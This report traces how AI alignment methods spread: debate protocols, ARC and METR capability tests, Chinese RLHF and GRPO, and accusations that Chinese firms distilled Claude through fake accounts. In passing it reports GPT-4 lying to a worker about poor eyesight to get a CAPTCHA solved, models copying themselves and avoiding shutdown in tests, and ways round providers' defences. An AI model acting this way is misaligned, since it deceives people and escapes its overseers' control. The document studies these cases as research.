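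Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If Alice claims 78,500, she must also say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure of 41,538, her total implies 36,962 in the upper half, two too many. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

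Irving and colleagues warned that these results were only analogies, since nobody expects real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that received six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time by itself and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### Debate at OpenAI and DeepMind

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with people in every role. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Irving said that Barnes kept finding flaws in the rules and fixing them until one flaw stopped the project. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument with a mistake that neither side could locate, so when asked where the mistake was, the honest debater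 could only say that there must be one.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it affects the prime-counting game too. Bob wins only if he knows which half contains the error, and for large enough numbers he can't count the primes either.

Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019. Barnes and Paul Christiano published their results in February and December 2020, so OpenAI's debate research continued for about a year without him. After Christiano and Barnes also left, OpenAI's published work in this area was mostly about criticism. In 2022, for example, Jan Leike and others trained models to point out flaws in answers, which corresponds to the two-statement row of the table.

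Dario Amodei, the third author of the debate paper, went on to run Anthropic. Researchers there have studied debate too, but Anthropic is much better known for Constitutional AI. Irving recalls disagreeing with Amodei at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behavior to keep behaving well as it became more capable, and Irving was much less confident of this. Amodei knew debate as well as almost anyone, so researchers evidently don't always prioritize the techniques they know.

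At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team and published his main debate result there in November 2023. The original theory let an honest debater run an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater wins with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

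DeepMind's largest published test of debate appeared in July 2024, after Irving had left. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 questions from each of nine tests. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued and models of equal or lower ability judged. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and with letting the judge answer alone.

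Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also usually beat judging alone, though giving the judge the article worked better. On text questions with no hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over judging alone. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged worse.

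Three rounds of argument were no better than one, which is discouraging for a theory that depends on long debates. The team also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had been wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw. Debate did clearly help when a model chose a wrong answer and argued for it, because judges noticed far more often if a second model argued back.

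These results came from prompting models rather than training them to debate, so they only partly test the 2018 proposal. They show that debate research at DeepMind continued after Irving left. He is not an author of the paper or named in its acknowledgments, though Jonah Brown-Cohen, his co-author on the 2023 theory, is one of the 11 authors.

Kenton and colleagues took most of their set-up and prompts from a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and others, some of them at Anthropic. They also relied on private communication with Khan's group, which told them, for example, that some of the earlier experiments had always listed the correct answer first. The order can sway a judge, as it did in Google's study of AI feedback. Kenton's team could use the published method without hiring anyone, but being able to ask Khan's group questions helped.

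### Debate at the UK AI Security Institute

Irving joined the British institute in 2024 and became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination was important and under-resourced. The institute's Alignment Team made scalable oversight its initial focus, according to the institute's introduction to a series of posts on debate.

At the institute, Irving and three colleagues put debate into a form that a regulator might use, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) divides the argument into four claims: the system has become good at debate, this means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The acknowledgments include Barnes and Brown-Cohen, who had worked on debate with Irving at OpenAI and DeepMind.

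The following month, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addressed the problem that Barnes had found. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. If the human judge can check that subclaim directly, her reward is

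$$\text{reward} = a\,(z - p)$$

where *p* is Bob's probability, *z* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says "too low" about one, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says "too high". Bob can therefore admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is without losing the debate. The full protocol repeats this over several rounds, with larger rewards toward the end, where the human judges.

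Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that he can produce them with not much more computation than Alice uses, but only if she makes few subclaims at a time. For *q* subclaims, the computation he needs grows as *q* times 2 to the power of 3*q*, so going from two subclaims to five multiplies it by 1,280.

However, Bob could defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every step, so the protocol's guarantee for an honest Alice covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 200/50, or 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most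 a 4% chance of being wrong. For a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step guarantees nothing about the conclusion. If Alice can't find a stable argument, she may lose even when she is telling the truth, which the designers preferred to accepting false claims.

This protocol was only partly the institute's work, because Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras were still at DeepMind. Irving's move had turned a collaboration within one company into one between a company and a government. All three also worked on *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

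Irving left the institute in 2026, for family reasons, to start Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to its launch announcement, the founders include two others from the Alignment Team and several people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They plan to pursue several approaches, including debate. They argue that separate organizations might exchange ideas only every six months, which would be too slow if superintelligence is a few years away. They also say that knowing which theorems to prove is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and mentorship. They were recruiting, so they had an interest in making this case. The institute has lost both Irving and Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, and it is too early to say what will become of debate there.

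By then the theory no longer depended on Irving. Three academics at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found an error in the main theorem of the prover-estimator paper, fixed it and became co-authors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a stronger guarantee. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute and cites the published protocols. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) revisits the PSPACE argument and argues that learning should be at the center of the theory.

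Experiments on debate have also continued without him. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. If the result in its title holds generally, DeepMind may have underestimated debate by using models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for weak judges, in a set-up that used debate to decide what to reward.

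Debate has still not become a standard way to train models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no frontier lab has been documented using such protocols in production. A lab might be doing so privately. Irving thinks the labs' plans include some version of scalable oversight, with models helping to supervise themselves, but scalable oversight covers much more than debate.

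### Capability tests from ARC and METR

Barnes built an evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test whether models could do dangerous things on their own. The team became METR in 2023. Christiano and Barnes brought experience from a frontier lab, but the tests were new.

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. ARC's testers connected it to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether it could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. In one test the model had to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and it told the worker it had poor eyesight. ARC judged GPT-4 ineffective at the overall task. But OpenAI's terms of access limited what ARC could conclude, because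 its testers couldn't fine-tune the model and hadn't tried the final version.

This agreement brought ARC's test to OpenAI without any of ARC's staff changing jobs. Anthropic also worked with the team and thanked it for help with Anthropic's 2023 policy, which tied safety measures to what the company's models could do. Tests also spread through publication. In 2024 METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks with results from human experts for comparison, and Google DeepMind later ran it on Gemini 2.5. DeepMind had already published its own dangerous-capability tests, so METR was not its only source.

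METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving used "METR curve" as a familiar term for this kind of measurement. He also said that the UK institute presented its own research to other governments together with METR's and Apollo Research's, and that those governments paid more attention to the combined research than they would have if the nonprofits had approached them directly.

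Staff still mattered, particularly for new government institutes that had to build testing teams quickly. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. He could help decide what to test and how to interpret the results, skills that are harder to learn from a list of tasks.

### A philosopher joins Anthropic

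Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to Anthropic, a frontier lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he would start in mid-November and help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec". He wrote substantial parts of the constitution that Anthropic published two months later.

Anthropic could have learned Carlsmith's views without hiring him, because he had already published them. At Open Philanthropy, he wrote long public reports on AI systems that seek power and on systems that behave well in training only so they can gain power later. His team wanted outsiders who didn't trust its staff to be able to follow the reasoning and say where it went wrong. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), from September 2025, two months before his move, explained how he thought the technical side of alignment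 could be solved. The talk was based on an essay from August.

After a researcher publishes an essay arguing that an AI shouldn't seek power, someone still has to turn the argument into text for training a particular model. The writer has to decide what Claude should do when two good principles conflict, defend the wording to colleagues, and revise it when they object. As an employee, Carlsmith could presumably also see how models responded to drafts. His move gave Anthropic his time and more of this practical judgment.

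It is hard to tell how much Carlsmith changed the text. Askell, the main author, is also a philosopher and had worked on Claude's character for years. Finding one of Carlsmith's earlier arguments there wouldn't show that he added it, because Askell could have read his essays before he arrived.

### The evidence for people and for papers

| | Debate | Capability tests | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
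| For people | Irving produced new theory at DeepMind and the UK institute, with some of the same co-authors | Two former OpenAI researchers started the work, and one later joined a government institute | Anthropic credits Carlsmith with writing parts of the text |
| For papers | DeepMind's experimenters adapted published prompts, and academics corrected a published theorem | DeepMind ran METR's published tasks | Carlsmith's main ideas were public before he moved |
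| Other routes | Private communication between research teams | Agreements giving testers access to models | None known |
| Use by frontier labs | Research, with no documented use in production | Tests before release | A document that Anthropic uses in training |

Irving's career is good evidence that a person can pursue the same research agenda at very different employers. The capability tests had more effect on what labs did, though fewer researchers are known to have moved into the labs with them. A lab can let outsiders test a finished model without changing how it trains the next one, but to use debate it would have to rebuild part of its training around a method that has so far given mixed results.

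## Chinese AI developers: returning researchers, papers and copied outputs

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baichuan each published a report on chat models they had trained with a reward model and PPO. Neither is known to have hired anyone from the teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that developed RLHF. Several senior researchers have since left American labs for Chinese companies. They arrived too late to have introduced those companies to the method, though they may have changed how the companies used it.

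### Senior researchers who moved

A returnee is a researcher who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in their home country, here usually China. The most senior recent case is Yonghui Wu, who left Google for ByteDance in February 2025 after 17 years. TechNode (2025) reported that he would lead foundational research at Seed, ByteDance's large-model team, in a role like that of a chief scientist. *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* (Osawa and Victor) described him as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini. Google used RLHF on Gemini, so Wu presumably knew how it worked there, but he became known for his work on machine translation. He is also an unusual returnee, since DevX reported that he would work from California.

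ByteDance later put its post-training departments under Wu, according to a machine-translated notice on the investing site Webull. He therefore has a say in how ByteDance uses RLHF. But he can't have introduced it there, because ByteDance researchers co-wrote *Secrets of RLHF* 19 months before he arrived.

Tencent hired Shunyu Yao from OpenAI and, on December 17, 2025, named him chief AI scientist and head of its language-model and AI infrastructure departments (Caixin Global, 2026). Yao had joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on agents (Yu, 2026). Such work is post-training, but its purpose is to make a model more capable. An unsigned profile, LabIndex's *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)*, credits him with rebuilding Tencent's pretraining and reinforcement learning from February 2026 and producing a new model in under three months. If that is right, he probably brought much unwritten know-how about training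 agents. Tencent had already described using DPO in 2024.

Yonglong Tian also moved from OpenAI to Tencent in July 2026, to work on models that handle images and text (Zheng, *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*, 2026). By September he headed multimodal models and reported to Yao, according to TechNode (2026). Such recruits don't always stay. TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) reported that Siyuan Qiao, who went from Google to ByteDance soon after Wu did, had left for Meta by November 2025.

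| Researcher | Move | Role in China | Alignment or post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonghui Wu | Google DeepMind to ByteDance, February 2025 | Head of foundational research at Seed | Oversees post-training; not known for alignment research |
| Siyuan Qiao | Google DeepMind to ByteDance, early 2025 | Member of the Seed team | Not known for either |
| Shunyu Yao | OpenAI to Tencent, December 2025 | Chief AI scientist | Post-training of agents |
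| Yonglong Tian | OpenAI to Tencent, July 2026 | Head of multimodal models | Mainly computer vision |
| Yaodong Yang | King's College London to Peking University, by 2022 | Professor | Alignment |

Yaodong Yang is the only one of the five whose main subject is alignment, and he didn't come from a frontier lab. He earned his doctorate at University College London and specialized in multi-agent reinforcement learning. He could bring that expertise to Peking University, but his group had to learn RLHF from others' publications.

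### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

A few famous recruits are weak evidence about the rest of a company's staff. DeepSeek is easier to study because it lists its contributors by name. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up everyone named as an author on its first five papers in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for a single year.

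In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution that added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4. The share of authors who had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions had barely changed, at 145 of 271 (53.5%). Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

Whether someone learned a lab's unwritten methods depends on where in the United States they worked. A visitor can learn a lot about machine learning in a year at an American university, but not how OpenAI manages its labelers. The 2025 study lists 65 American institutions. Google appears once, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear.

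Even these counts probably overstate the authors' foreign experience, because a catalog like OpenAlex can merge people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston credit Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist has the same name. They have DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, though Liang studied at Zhejiang University and built his business in Hangzhou. Merging two people usually adds affiliations, so the true share trained wholly in China may be well above 55%. (The problem isn't confined to catalogs. A second Shunyu Yao worked at Anthropic and then went to Google DeepMind.)

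Researchers who have spent their careers in China may still have trained with foreign companies. Daya Guo, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, though that lab did not develop RLHF.

DeepSeek also credited about 30 data annotators on its V3 paper, alongside 148 researchers and engineers. It had evidently built some of its own labeling operation, the part of RLHF that published papers explain worst.

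### Learning RLHF by reading and rebuilding

Like the volunteers and small companies in the West, Chinese researchers wrote about the problems they had with RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance, is mostly about why PPO fails. The researchers trained an English reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons and a Chinese one on about 39,000 comparisons of their own.

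With ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. The Fudan team found that three other measurements gave better warning: the length of the answers, the KL divergence from the starting model, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. The team had to learn this from failed runs, while an engineer at OpenAI might have learned it from a colleague.

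They then tested the known tricks for stabilizing PPO and combined the ones that worked into a version they called PPO-max. It puts rewards on a common scale and cuts off extreme values. It adds a KL penalty, limits the size of updates and mixes in some pretraining text so that the model doesn't lose abilities it gained in pretraining. It also trains the value function before the main run starts, as CarperAI had done.

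*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Yang's group, dealt with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had reported. Meta had trained two reward models and combined their scores by a fixed rule. Yang's group asked labelers to judge the two qualities separately, then trained a reward model *R* for helpfulness and a cost model *C* for harm. The cost is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a safe one. In simplified form, training solves

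$$\max_{\text{model}}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$$

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of helpfulness. Nobody has to choose it in advance, because it rises when the model's average cost is above the limit (zero, in this version) and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 0.5, and a more cautious one has a reward of 1.2 and a cost of −0.5. When λ, the weight on cost, is 0.5, the detailed answer scores higher, 1.75 to 1.45. If the model is still too harmful on average and λ rises to 1, the cautious answer scores higher, 1.7 to 1.5. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Stanford model, fell from 53% to 2.5% on the team's test prompts. Those prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so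 ordinary users would have seen a much lower starting rate.

OpenAI had already published a version of PPO with a multiplier in 2019, in a paper Dario Amodei co-wrote on simulated robots. Yang's group knew constrained reinforcement learning well and saw that it fit a problem in RLHF. Meta's Thomas Scialom had a similar advantage when he began working on Llama 2.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), from Zhipu (now Z.ai outside China) and Tsinghua University, reports on a commercial product. Labelers tended to prefer longer answers, so the reward model learned to reward length for its own sake. To correct this, the team grouped its comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won half the time. Some prompts produced high scores whatever the answer, so the team also subtracted the score of a reference answer to the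 same prompt from each answer's score. The resulting model won about 15% more comparisons than the version with only supervised training.

All three papers build on published Western work, and none has an author known to have worked on RLHF at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Chinese RLHF is a stronger example than Meta's of a technique spreading without researchers moving, because several groups adopted it separately. Released models and data did help them. The *Secrets* team, for example, would have spent more on its English reward model without Anthropic's comparisons.

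### GRPO and the traffic in the other direction

DeepSeek's first language-model paper, in January 2024, used DPO, which the Stanford team had published eight months earlier. A month later, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the company's own algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

PPO encourages an answer when it does better than expected, and it gets the expectation from the value function, often a network as large as the model itself. GRPO does without this network. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and each answer's reward, *r*, is compared with those of the others:

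$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*A* is the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 answers, which makes this less likely, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%.

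GRPO maximizes whatever reward it is given, so it isn't in itself an alignment technique. For R1, in January 2025, DeepSeek mostly rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. In the last stage it also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the harmlessness model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answer. DeepSeek-V3's use of written principles to judge answers was part of the same effort to reward answers that can't simply be marked right or wrong.

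Western developers adopted GRPO quickly. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI replaced PPO with it in an updated Tülu 3 model in February 2025, and the French company Mistral used a modified version for its Magistral models that June. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Nature that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models. None of this required anyone to leave DeepSeek for another job. GRPO's formula fits on one line, and the method removes a part of PPO that was hard to get right.

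Data from Yang's group also spread abroad. In 2024, researchers led by Domenic Rosati at Dalhousie University in Canada used the group's BeaverTails collection of harmful and safe answers to study how to stop people from training the safeguards out of a model. There is less evidence that PPO-max or Zhipu's length balancing spread abroad under those names, though others may have used the same techniques without credit.

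### Accusations of copying

OpenAI researchers suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper in Nature that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though R1's base model would have been trained on AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't rule out copying. But other labs had tried DeepSeek's training method, and Tunstall thought their results showed it was probably good enough without copied outputs.

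The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defenses, according to a memo quoted in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the list from three companies to seven, with much larger numbers for some.

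| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Claude's written reasoning, to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning, and answers to pass to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning, and answers to pass to its own customers |
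| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, and judgments of its own models' outputs |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | New answers to its users' conversations, and judgments of quality |

Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company, but it gave no counts for either. The totals don't measure how much training data each company got. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own models'. It says they saved at least some of these exchanges, but a company could also forward requests just to please its customers.

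The accused companies have mostly said nothing. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba didn't answer the state-run Global Times after Anthropic accused it in June. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

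The Chinese government has replied more fully. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the claims lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also pointed out that Chinese models now follow American ones very closely. That is a weak defense if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that in September, after the American security agencies' advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice. Distillation is common, but Anthropic is complaining about fake accounts and stolen payment details.

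The evidence is weakest for the most prominent case, Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a post that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Researchers pointed out that nobody had published evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September account supports the charge that Moonshot copied Claude, but in its most detailed example the great majority of requests went to Opus, not Fable.

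On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, and Anthropic has used distillation to argue for export controls on chips. Still, several companies and agencies have described similar behavior, so a lot of copying probably took place. The disclosures don't show how much it contributed to Chinese models, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out.

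### Whether copying brings alignment with it

In September Anthropic repeated its claim about safeguards more firmly, saying they "do not transfer" to a distilled model, and again gave no test results. Kratsios had argued in a White House memo, summarized by ASIS International, that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out security protocols.

Some of Claude's safeguards are separate from the model, so copying its answers can't transfer them. Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous requests, and it can ban accounts. Z.ai reportedly gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of such protections and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model.

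A model trained on Claude's outputs can learn behavior such as refusing to help with a weapon if the outputs include examples of it, and STAR-1's small training set made a model much safer. But according to Anthropic, the Chinese companies mostly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning. A transcript of Claude fixing a bug contains very little about when to refuse.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through training data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Qwen and Kimi have their own base models, so they probably wouldn't pick up Claude's values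 from its code in this way.

Judgments are more likely to transfer alignment. Anthropic says that Z.ai and Xiaomi, like DeepSeek, had Claude grade answers. But the grades cover only the qualities the companies asked about, and the companies can also ask for behavior that Anthropic wouldn't choose. In some prompts, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

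### Usefulness and catastrophic risk

All the main Chinese developers were using post-training to make their models more useful well before late 2026. Commercial pressure explains most of this, as it did at Meta. Since August 2023, Chinese law has also required companies that offer generative AI to the public to make sure its output upholds "core socialist values", so they needed ways to control that output whether or not a returning researcher recommended them.

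Research on catastrophic risk, such as models that deceive their developers or escape control, has spread much less and mainly outside the companies. In December 2024 a team at Fudan tested whether two open models could copy themselves, as ARC had done with GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%, though their task was easier than GPT-4's because they already had access to their own files. Yang's group found that language models tend to drift back toward their behavior before alignment when they are trained further. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks, similar in form to Western labs' frameworks.

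Chinese scientists could read Western papers, and some also had personal contact with the researchers who wrote them. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, has met Western researchers at a series of private dialogues on AI safety since 2023 and signed joint warnings with them. Because of his standing, he may have done more than a younger recruit could to persuade others in China to take AI safety seriously, though he is a theorist and didn't bring home an alignment technique. He also founded the undergraduate program that trained Shunyu Yao.

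None of the senior researchers who moved from Google or OpenAI is reported to have gone to China to work on catastrophic risk. ByteDance has appointed a head of "AI security", according to the Webull notice, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the job could cover anything from stopping hackers to alignment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by September 2026 Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking.

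## What limits movers and what limits publication

About two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI, Jan Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic. In many other places, OpenAI could have made him wait by using a non-compete, a clause that bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all non-competes since 1872, and a law that took effect in 2024 extended this to contracts signed elsewhere.

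The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley succeeded partly because California didn't enforce non-competes, whereas Massachusetts did. The usual explanation had been cultural: engineers in California changed firms often and talked freely, while companies along Route 128 near Boston kept to themselves.

Gilson saw a collective action problem. Suppose five companies compete, and whenever one enforces non-competes, it gains 2 points and each of the others loses 1, because they learn less from its former staff. Each company gains 2 by enforcing them, whatever the others do. But if all five do so, each gains 2 and loses 4, so they all end up worse off than if none had. A law that stops everyone from enforcing non-competes solves this problem. Gilson thought California had been lucky, because its legislators passed such a law in 1872, long before the semiconductor industry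 existed. Later research found that computer workers changed jobs more often in California but workers in other industries there did not, so the law probably only partly explains the computer workers' mobility.

DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of DeepMind's British staff had non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers a year. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about their contracts.

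Open models typically match closed ones within about four months, so a researcher who waits a year to start a new job may remember settings that are out of date. Their sense of which methods are worth a team's time should last longer.

### Skill, memory and files

California does enforce trade-secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A competitor may work out the same information independently but may not use a stolen copy. The law doesn't cover an employee's general skill, and a judge can't stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know.

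Suppose an engineer who ran RLHF at one lab moves to another. The figures here are invented.

| What the engineer brings | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a reward model's scores become less reliable as the model in training drifts away from the answers it learned from | General skill | Papers describe the problem, and anyone experienced would know it |
| A habit of reading samples before trusting a score | General skill | It is part of doing the job well |
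| Remembering that the old lab retrained its reward model every nine days on a 70:30 mix of data | Possibly a secret, even if nothing was written down | The details are specific, valuable and unpublished |
| Knowing that the old lab spent six months on a method that failed | Disputed | Courts have sometimes protected knowledge of failures, but nobody can forget it on request |
| A copy of the preference dataset | A trade secret, if the lab restricted access to it | It cost the lab money, and a competitor would otherwise have to pay for its own |

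The law protects data much better than know-how. Copying a dataset leaves a record, but a former employer would struggle to prove that someone had used a remembered ratio, because the new lab could have found a similar one by experiment. Gilson noted that a company enforcing a non-compete only has to show where its former employee works, while a trade-secret claim requires proof that the information was secret and that someone took or used it.

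### The lawsuits

In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. Federal judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order affected Li much like a non-compete, but it was based on xAI's claim that he had copied files.

The next month xAI sued OpenAI as well, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new one. The dismissed complaint described what former employees had done but very little that OpenAI itself had done.

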